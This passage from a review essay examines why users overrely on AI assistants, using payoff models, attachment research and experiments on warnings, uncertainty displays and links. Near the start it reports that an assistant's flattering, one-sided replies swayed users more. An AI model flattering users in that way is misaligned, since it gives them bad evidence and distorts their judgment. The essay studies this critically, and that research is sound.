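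The same result is hard to explain with the expected-payoff model, because people who think an adviser is more competent should give more weight to its verdict. The model fits better with the finding that flattery had more influence on participants who considered the adviser objective, as would be expected if they treated its verdict as evidence. The arguments in the replies may also have influenced participants more than their source did. Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so participants were more likely to see reasons for only one side.

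A warm style made no difference to people's judgments in these experiments, but it increased agreement with wrong answers in Yazan and colleagues' study. That increase is a single result with a p-value of 0.03, which is weak evidence against a null result from 804 people. The tasks were also very different, and warmth may matter more for a trivia question, where the user has no opinion to defend, than for a quarrel.

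### Poor alternatives

People also stay in relationships because they lack better alternatives. In the survey of ChatGPT users, the quality of the alternatives had no significant effect on commitment, but this result may reflect the survey's questions more than the users' attitudes. People who found ChatGPT easy and fun to use also rated its alternatives more highly, when competing products should have looked worse to them by comparison. They may have been rating chatbots in general.

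Users often mention alternatives when they describe their chatbot use. Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 people from Reddit forums about AI companions. Several turned to a chatbot when nobody else was available. One described waking at night unable to tell an asthma attack from an anxiety attack, with no friend or therapist to call. Another complained that therapists are absent when problems arise, whereas "ChatGPT was there always". The interviews describe why people use chatbots but don't measure how often they accept mistakes. Not all participants became more dependent, since some used chatbots more over time, but others kept their use steady or drifted away.

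Using an assistant may make other sources of help less appealing. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model remembered earlier conversations with one group, had a survey-based profile of each person in another, and had no personal information about the third. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking people had fallen in the memory and no-information groups, but not in the profile group. These users may be belittling their alternatives, as committed partners do, but the results concern attitudes towards seeking advice, and the fall may have another cause because no group went without AI.

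For work tasks, the alternative that matters most is usually the user's own skill. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, tested a 12-item scale that separates two kinds of dependence:

- **Instrumental dependency** is reliance on a model for tasks and decisions. One item is "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions".
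- **Relationship dependency** is reliance on a model for company. One item is "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion".

Earlier scales mostly adapt the criteria for addiction and don't separate dependence on a model for tasks from dependence on it for companionship, so a programmer who uses a model all day and a lonely person who confides in one could get the same score. Tran and colleagues measured the two separately in 386 Spanish users and found them related but distinct. People who scored higher on either also considered their model more trustworthy, but Tran and colleagues didn't test whether dependent users accept more of a model's errors. They recruited only people who used a model almost daily or felt significantly dependent on it, so the results don't cover occasional users.

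People may depend on a model because they trust it, or persuade themselves that it is trustworthy because they depend on it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that in a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more emotionally dependent. Trust may therefore come before attachment, in which case a correlation between attachment and overreliance would not show that attachment caused the overreliance.

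### Lost skill and workplace pressure

Poor alternatives lower the value of refusing an answer, so the payoff model makes specific predictions about their effect. Suppose the user in the contract example has relied on the assistant for so long that their chance of finding the right notice period alone has fallen from 90% to 70%. Working alone is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 − 6 = −5. The table compares this with other changes to the user's situation.

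| Situation | Right when working alone | Value of refusing | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 1 | 0.70 |
| Skill has faded | 70% | −5 | 0.50 |
| Skill has faded and effort rises from 6 to 9 | 70% | −8 | 0.40 |
| Original skill, penalty of 14 for refusing | 90% | −13 | 0.23 |

With an assistant that is right 60% of the time, fading skill has the same effect as the deadline did earlier: the user stops working alone, and their accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. By then the user would be right only 70% of the time alone, so a researcher who compares the assistant with the user's present ability would find a loss of 10 percentage points and miss the 20 points lost through fading skill. An experiment with a single session can't detect those 20 points because it measures only the skill participants have at the time.

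Under the model, a user can accept the assistant's answers without feeling anything for it or overestimating it. Someone with high instrumental dependency may know exactly how unreliable the assistant is and accept its answers because they can no longer do much better without it. Relationship dependency doesn't give them that reason. If instrumental dependency predicted acceptance of errors and relationship dependency didn't, poor alternatives would be a better explanation than attachment. Researchers could test this by giving people both halves of the scale before an experiment like Yazan and colleagues' and measuring how well the same people do without help.

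An employer can also make the alternatives worse. With the penalty of 14 in the table, the user should accept an assistant that is right only a quarter of the time. With a penalty of 24, even a wrong answer leaves the user better off than refusing, so they should accept whatever the assistant produces. Most people would call this coercion, although it doesn't count as coercion under the trust index.

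The effect depends on what the employer requires. A rule that staff must consult the assistant doesn't force anyone to accept its answers. An employee can ask it for the notice period, read the contract anyway and avoid the penalty. The pressure to accept comes from conditions that make disagreement harder, such as a quota that leaves no time to read contracts or a manager who wants an explanation for every override. Two firms with the same rule about using AI could therefore have very different rates of overreliance.

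Users' beliefs about an assistant's accuracy can help separate such pressure from loyalty. An employee who accepts answers because of a quota has no reason to think the assistant is more accurate. That employee should start checking answers again when the quota is lifted, while a loyal user should keep accepting them with or without a quota. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to vary the quota, ask people how accurate they think the assistant is, and count the wrong answers they accept.

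### Investments

Rusbult's third source of commitment, investments, has obvious counterparts in AI, all of which concern attachment. An assistant may store months of conversations, and a user may have built prompts and work routines around it. Companion users also invest emotionally. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), which develops a scale for such bonds, finds that people confide in an AI when they are distressed or happy and comfort it when it appears upset. The paper suggests that this effort may deepen commitment, as Rusbult's research would imply. Some of the Replika users in the survey of 29 had role-played life events that would be major investments in a human relationship.

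Users lose their investments in an assistant, such as the stored history, if they switch to another one, but not if they check an answer. Opening the contract to check the notice period takes only time. In the payoff table, then, a history with an assistant is a reason to ask it first, but not to believe its answers. That history could still lead to overreliance indirectly, if the user comes to trust the assistant more than its record supports or finds it unpleasant to doubt something they feel close to.

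Akbulut and colleagues tested one such investment, stored memory, and measured whether participants accepted errors. After the fifth day, participants had to list unusual uses for a paperclip. They could copy from 20 suggestions in an AI window, ten of which the researchers considered impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. Participants whose model remembered them accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions on average than those whose model didn't, and participants whose model had a profile accepted 0.17 more, but neither difference was significant.

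This is the most direct test of the question, but it can't rule out an effect of attachment. Participants in all three groups felt closer to the model as the days passed, and the groups felt equally close, so comparing them shows whether memory leads to overreliance, not whether closeness does. The suggestions also had nothing to do with relationships, so any rapport from the conversations may not have affected how participants judged them.

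The payoffs were also a problem. Participants expected 10 cents for each plausible use, up to 20 uses, and another $2 if all 20 were plausible, with no deduction for impossible ones. Someone who could think of only a few uses had nothing to lose by copying the whole list, whatever they thought of it, so by the exposure condition for a trust game they weren't trusting the AI. Some of the "impossible" uses are also possible. A magnetised paperclip can replace a compass needle, so a participant who accepted that suggestion may have known more than the researchers assumed.

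Participants whose model remembered them did accept about half a suggestion more from the plausible half of the list. But memory may have made people a little more willing to accept anything, because the uncertainty range for impossible suggestions includes an effect of the same size. The result therefore doesn't show that memory improved people's judgment by making them accept more good suggestions without accepting more bad ones. Akbulut and colleagues treated the result for plausible suggestions as exploratory and didn't correct it for the number of tests they ran.

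A better test could use the same data, which include a daily closeness rating for each of the 992 participants and a count of the impossible suggestions each one accepted. If those who grew closest to the model accepted the most, that would be some evidence for the relational account, although people who are generally trusting might both grow closer to the model and accept more of its suggestions.

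It's also unclear how much attachment depends on a long history. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 users of AI companions and then had 110 of them chat with a generic bot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, participants' perceptions of the bot had moved significantly closer to their perceptions of their own companions. People who saw their own companion in a certain way also tended to see the new bot that way. The study measured perceptions and attachment, not acceptance of errors. Still, if much of the relationship comes from the users themselves, they may lose less by switching than the investment model suggests, and may trust a new assistant before they have evidence that it is reliable.

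A change to a model could provide a natural experiment. When a company withdraws a model or alters it so much that users no longer recognise it, users lose some of what they invested in it, while their work and the consequences of a wrong answer stay the same. If that investment made them accept errors, they should check more carefully afterwards. The replacement would have to be about as accurate as the old model, and users would have to know that. Otherwise, they might check more because they expected more errors.

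## What does this mean for calibrating user trust?

Trust is calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) adds two requirements, resolution and specificity, which trust can fail to meet even when it matches capability on average. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when capability changes. Someone who trusts an assistant that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust follows the particular function and moment or only the system as a whole. For example, a user might rightly trust an assistant to find the notice period in a contract but not to add up the fees.

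Neither the trust index nor payoff commitment can show whether trust is calibrated, because neither formula includes the system's reliability or the user's estimate of it. A designer can work out from the contract's payoffs that the assistant has to be right at least 70% of the time, but not whether it is or whether users think so. Lee and See say that people base trust on a system's performance, the process by which it works, and its intended purpose. The trustee's half of the payoff table has some bearing on purpose, since it includes any motive to mislead, but it doesn't cover performance or process.

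Knowing exactly how often an assistant errs doesn't guarantee that a user will rely on it appropriately either. As the contract example showed, the user may still accept its answer to save effort. Such a user would learn nothing new from a warning, so the designer would have to make checking easier or change who bears the consequences of an error.

### Counting errors

The simplest measures of appropriate reliance are the share of wrong advice that people accept and the share of right advice that they reject. Both need to be low, because a person could bring the first to zero by rejecting all advice or the second to zero by accepting all of it.

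Newer measures account for what people thought before they saw the advice. As Raees and Papangelis explain, relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, also count cases where the person and the AI are wrong in different ways, because switching from one wrong answer to another gains nothing. They divide the rate of accepting good advice by the rate of accepting bad advice. A ratio of 1 means people accept both equally often, and a higher ratio means they can partly tell good advice from bad.

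For numerical answers, researchers measure reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who guesses 400, hears 600 and settles on 500 has a weight of one half. Researchers then have to decide how much movement counts as relying, and that choice can change the result.

### Relying too often, or on the wrong answers

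People can accept bad advice because they accept too much advice overall, or because they can't tell which advice is bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates these causes by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

Suppose a user has read 100 contracts and disagrees with the assistant about the notice period in all of them, and that one of the two is right each time. Sixty contracts are standard, and the assistant is right about 54 of those. Forty are unusual, and the assistant is right about only 8. The framework needs four scores:

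- **Baseline:** the better of two fixed policies. Always accepting the assistant's answer gives 62 right answers and never accepting it gives 38, so the baseline is 62.
- **Benchmark:** the best possible use of the available information. Accepting on standard contracts and refusing on unusual ones gives 54 + 32 = 86.
- **Actual performance:** this user accepts 50 answers about standard contracts and 20 about unusual ones, and can't pick out the errors within either kind. That gives 45 + 1 + 4 + 16 = 66.
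- **Benchmark at the same reliance:** an ideal decision-maker who also had to accept 70 answers would accept all 60 standard ones and 10 unusual ones, and get 54 + 2 + 24 = 80.

The benchmark beats the baseline by 24 answers, which is the most that combining the two sources can add. Reliance loss is the share of those 24 that the user loses by accepting too often or too rarely, which is (86 − 80)/24 = 0.25. Discrimination loss is the share lost by accepting the wrong answers, which is (80 − 66)/24 = 0.58. With the contract's payoffs of 10 and −20, every difference would be 30 times larger, so neither loss would change.

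A general warning makes the user accept 10 fewer answers of each kind. With a label that marks unusual contracts, the user still accepts 70 answers, but chooses the best ones.

| | No remedy | General warning | Label on unusual contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, of 38 | 21 | 12 | 14 |
| Right answers accepted, of 62 | 49 | 38 | 56 |
| Ratio of the two acceptance rates | 1.43 | 1.94 | 2.45 |
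| Reliance loss | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Final answers right, of 100 | 66 | 64 | 80 |

A researcher who measured only overreliance would prefer the warning, although it leaves the user with fewer right answers. The ratio also improves, even though the user is no better at telling good answers from bad and now accepts too few (50, when 60 is ideal) instead of too many (70).

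Something like this may have misled researchers. The framework's developers reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had blamed overreliance when the AI's explanations failed to improve results. People did accept too much advice, but in the reanalysis this accounted for very little of the loss in performance. Nearly all of it came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. Teaching them that the AI was less reliable than they thought would barely have improved their results.

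The reanalysis probably overstates discrimination loss because its main benchmark assumes an ideal decision-maker who knows the pattern in the data. When every question is different, that effectively means knowing the right answer to each one, a standard nobody could meet. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar questions together to make the benchmark more realistic.

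The framework also assumes people form their own answer before they see the AI's, so it leaves out the effort an assistant saves. If a user accepts a slightly worse answer to save an hour, the framework measures only the lost accuracy.

### What a designer can change

Each remedy for overreliance changes at least one of four things, and the two accounts disagree about which of them matter.

| What changes | Examples | Account that predicts success | What to measure first |
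|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about reliability | Warnings, uncertainty displays, feedback | Expected payoffs | Users' estimates of accuracy for each kind of question, against the real figures |
| Cost of checking | Links to sources, quotations | Expected payoffs | How long a check takes and how often it exposes an error |
| Perceived partnership | Less warmth or flattery | Relational | Whether users who feel closer accept more errors at the same estimated accuracy |
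| Alternatives | Kept skills, easy exit, human help | Both | How well users do without the assistant, and at what effort |

Friction, such as a delay or a missing final step, makes accepting an answer more work, so checking it takes less extra effort.

### Three remedies in one experiment

Bo and colleagues compared three remedies with 400 people recruited online. Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas in one jar and jellybeans in another. After answering alone, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The researchers gave good and bad advice about equally often. One group saw the plain advice, a second also saw a disclaimer telling them to verify it, and a third saw red highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth group instead saw an "implicit answer",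 which argued for an option without naming it or left out the last step of a calculation.

The table gives the results for the LSAT questions, for people whose first answer differed from the advice.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

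Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. They also reduced acceptance of right advice, but not significantly. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04).

This result is weak evidence for disclaimers. It is one of 36 comparisons that Bo and colleagues report, and each group made only about 170 relevant decisions on the LSAT questions. The reported p-values also appear to come from one-sided tests, because they are close to 0.5 where two groups had identical rates, and an ordinary two-sided test would give values close to 1. The disclaimer's two-sided p-value would be about 0.08. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Each person also saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues expect users to stop noticing a warning that never changes.

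No remedy improved the ratio for the jars. When the researchers counted any movement toward the advice as reliance, implicit answers cut reliance on bad advice from 85% to 57% and on good advice from 91% to 67%. Many people apparently saw an unfinished calculation and ignored it. Those who had to work out the answer also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took for their first estimate. This fits the expected-payoff model, in which people drop advice, good or bad, when it becomes too much work to use.

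The LSAT results also show that accepting less AI advice can leave users worse off. Participants got 36% of these questions right alone and 46% after seeing the advice. Copying every AI answer would have got them about 50%. They earned a bonus for right answers and lost nothing for wrong ones, so the average participant would have earned more by accepting more advice. A remedy that reduced acceptance of all advice, right or wrong, would have lowered their earnings.

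People also did not seem to know when they had gone wrong. Across all groups, their confidence in their LSAT answers rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the AI than after a right one. But in the disclaimer group, people who switched to the AI's answer gained less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right.

### Warnings that say where to look

Studies of general warnings in other settings are no more encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on whether people notice and act on AI errors, and finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, the intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce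 the influence of the specific falsehoods they read.

By contrast, people in another experiment caught more errors in three kinds of task when they were told where an AI system tends to fail. We would expect this from the worked example, because a general warning lowers p for every answer, while a description of weak spots lowers it for the answers more likely to be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues consider the evidence for targeted warnings promising but limited. They also note that experiments have usually covered a single subject, such as medicine, so nobody has shown that people scrutinise risky subjects more than safe ones.

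### Displays of uncertainty

An uncertainty display could do the same automatically by marking the answers, or parts of answers, most likely to be wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three versions on 192 people. Each participant answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong about four of them, and could click on its links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other three groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

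None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without a display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one. Shading made people agree with the model more often (73% against 67%), and the increase was similar for right and wrong answers. The diagram made people check less, as they were less likely to search the web (25% against 34%) and clicked on fewer links. The size of the drop in clicks is unclear, because the paper gives this group an overall rate of 32% but rates of 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, which can't average to 32%.

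People who saw the diagram accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no display (52% in both groups). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources, but if so, they should have judged it better. It seems more likely that looking at the diagram felt like checking the answer. One participant explained, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information".

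An uncertainty display can only help people tell right answers from wrong ones if its scores differ between them. The experiment used scores typical of current methods, which often show high confidence in wrong answers. The researchers also chose questions with a balance of right and wrong answers and of high and low uncertainty. If high uncertainty was equally common among right and wrong answers, participants could not have used it to find errors. The experiment is a fair test of how people react to such displays, but not of what a well-calibrated one could achieve. Before testing a display on users, a designer should check whether the assistant's wrong answers get higher uncertainty scores than its right ones.

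Feedback avoids this problem because people learn how earlier answers turned out, as players did after every round of the trust games with labelled bots. An office could do the same by having someone check a random sample of accepted answers and report the error rate for each kind of contract.

### Making checks cheaper

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered eight factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The assistant was right half the time, and its answers came with an explanation, three links, both, or neither. When it was right and gave no links, an explanation raised agreement from 67% to 78%, but explanations also raised agreement with wrong answers. Links, by contrast, reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones, according to the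 summary in *PaperTrail* (2026).

The difference makes sense if people check more when checking takes less effort, because a link takes them to independent evidence in one click. Explanations that contradicted themselves also made checking easy. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did this, including one that gave "yes" as the answer to the question about Brazil and then listed populations of 213 million and 430 million. The researchers had noticed in an earlier, smaller study that such contradictions made people suspicious.

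The links in the main experiment were unusually good. They were real, relevant and mostly accurate even when the assistant's answer was wrong, so a user who clicked could often see the mistake. In the smaller study, people using ChatGPT encountered broken or irrelevant links. In 4 of the 30 cases where they checked sources, they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

The more reliable the assistant is, the less effort a check must take to be worthwhile. In the contract example, accepting a wrong answer leaves the user 21 units worse off, so a check that always exposes errors is worth 21 times the probability of an error. To convert this to minutes, suppose that the 6 units of effort needed to read the whole contract correspond to an hour.

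| Assistant is right | A check is worth | Longest check worth making |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 5.25 | 52 minutes |
| 95% of the time | 1.05 | 10 minutes |
| 99% of the time | 0.21 | 2 minutes |

As assistants improve, sensible users will stop making some checks, and the remaining errors will get through more easily. A designer who wants people to keep checking has to make checks faster at the same rate as the assistant improves. A user who thinks an assistant is right 95% of the time, when it is right only 75% of the time, will also skip a half-hour check that would be well worth the time. A correct figure for the assistant's accuracy would help this user more than better links.

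### Checking without distrust

Designers may be able to get people to check a chatbot's answers without undermining their trust. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users, most of them students who used one daily. Two thirds said they double-check information before acting on it, while just over a third said they generally trust the answers. People who trusted chatbots reported checking about as often as people who didn't (r = 0.01).

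The finding is less firm than it looks. Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, and people tend to overstate how much they check. When Pyae left out five people who gave the same answer to every question, the correlation became −0.12, with a plausible range from −0.28 to 0.04. That range is compatible with a weak tendency for trusting users to check less, as more trusting people did in the browsing records from the experiment on warm and neutral chatbots.

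Still, older evidence suggests that trusting people can be good at catching errors. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 19%. The researchers had expected the opposite, and the result held when the automation's reliability stayed constant.

The kinds of content that Pyae's respondents check also suggest that distrust isn't their only reason for checking. About 68% said they always verify facts, 52% numbers, and 37% creative ideas. A wrong fact does more harm than a dull idea, and facts are easier to check, so the expected-payoff model would predict this order even for someone who trusted the chatbot equally in all three. Designers would do better to record whether people check than to infer it from how much they say they trust the system. Nearly all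 the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured reliance, but few directly measured whether people doubted an answer or checked it.

### Tone

Making an assistant less warm or flattering should reduce overreliance if people accept answers partly because they feel they have a partner. But in the one experiment where warmth made people accept more wrong answers, it probably made them accept more right ones too. A neutral tone may therefore, like the general warning in the worked example, lower reliance without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. That is an improvement only if users were accepting too much to begin with. Removing flattery is easier to justify, because a reply that sides with users regardless of the facts gives them bad evidence as well as making them feel good.

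An experiment cited by Villavicencio and colleagues gives some support to the idea that people respond to who seems to be speaking. Wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but" misled people less than answers without such a phrase, and the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but" reduced the effect of wrong answers less. The two phrases carry much the same information, so a model based only on beliefs about accuracy does not easily explain the difference. But people may read the first phrase as a comment on this particular answer and the second as boilerplate, in which case the first lowers p more. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to ask people how likely the answer is to be right after each phrase, before they choose. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the effect of emotional attachment on reliance in practical tasks as a question that still needs research.

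### Better alternatives

Both accounts predict that people will rely less on an assistant when they have a better alternative. In the contract example, a user who can ask a helpful colleague stops accepting answers from an assistant that is right 75% of the time. Paying people a bonus for independent work changes the payoffs in a similar way, but people may then also refuse good advice.

Raees and Papangelis list second opinions and designs that force people to think before accepting an answer among the remedies that improved appropriate reliance. They list displays of AI uncertainty, and explanations based on examples or on the features the AI used, among those with no effect. Each finding rests on only a few experiments, and 20 of the 22 experiments in their review used people without expertise in the task. A second opinion has an advantage over a warning because it also provides information.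 When two advisers disagree, the user can see which answers to examine, which reduces discrimination loss.

Maintaining users' skills should help in the same two ways. A skilled user gains more from rejecting an answer and is more likely to notice when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues worry about a loop in which people who stop solving problems themselves become less able to judge how far to trust the system. They think the loss of mental arithmetic to calculators matters less, because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow.

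One way to keep people in practice is to have them answer before they see the AI's answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalyzes an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's relied on it at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to accept its advice. Answering first also loses most of the time the assistant would save, so it suits training and a sample of important cases better than everyday use. It is unknown whether it preserves skill over months, and Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly neglected how reliance develops over time. An employer could find out by having staff do a few contracts a month without the assistant and recording their accuracy and speed.

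An easy exit, such as a way to take stored conversations to another provider, lets users leave an assistant that has become unreliable, but it doesn't make the notice period easier to check.
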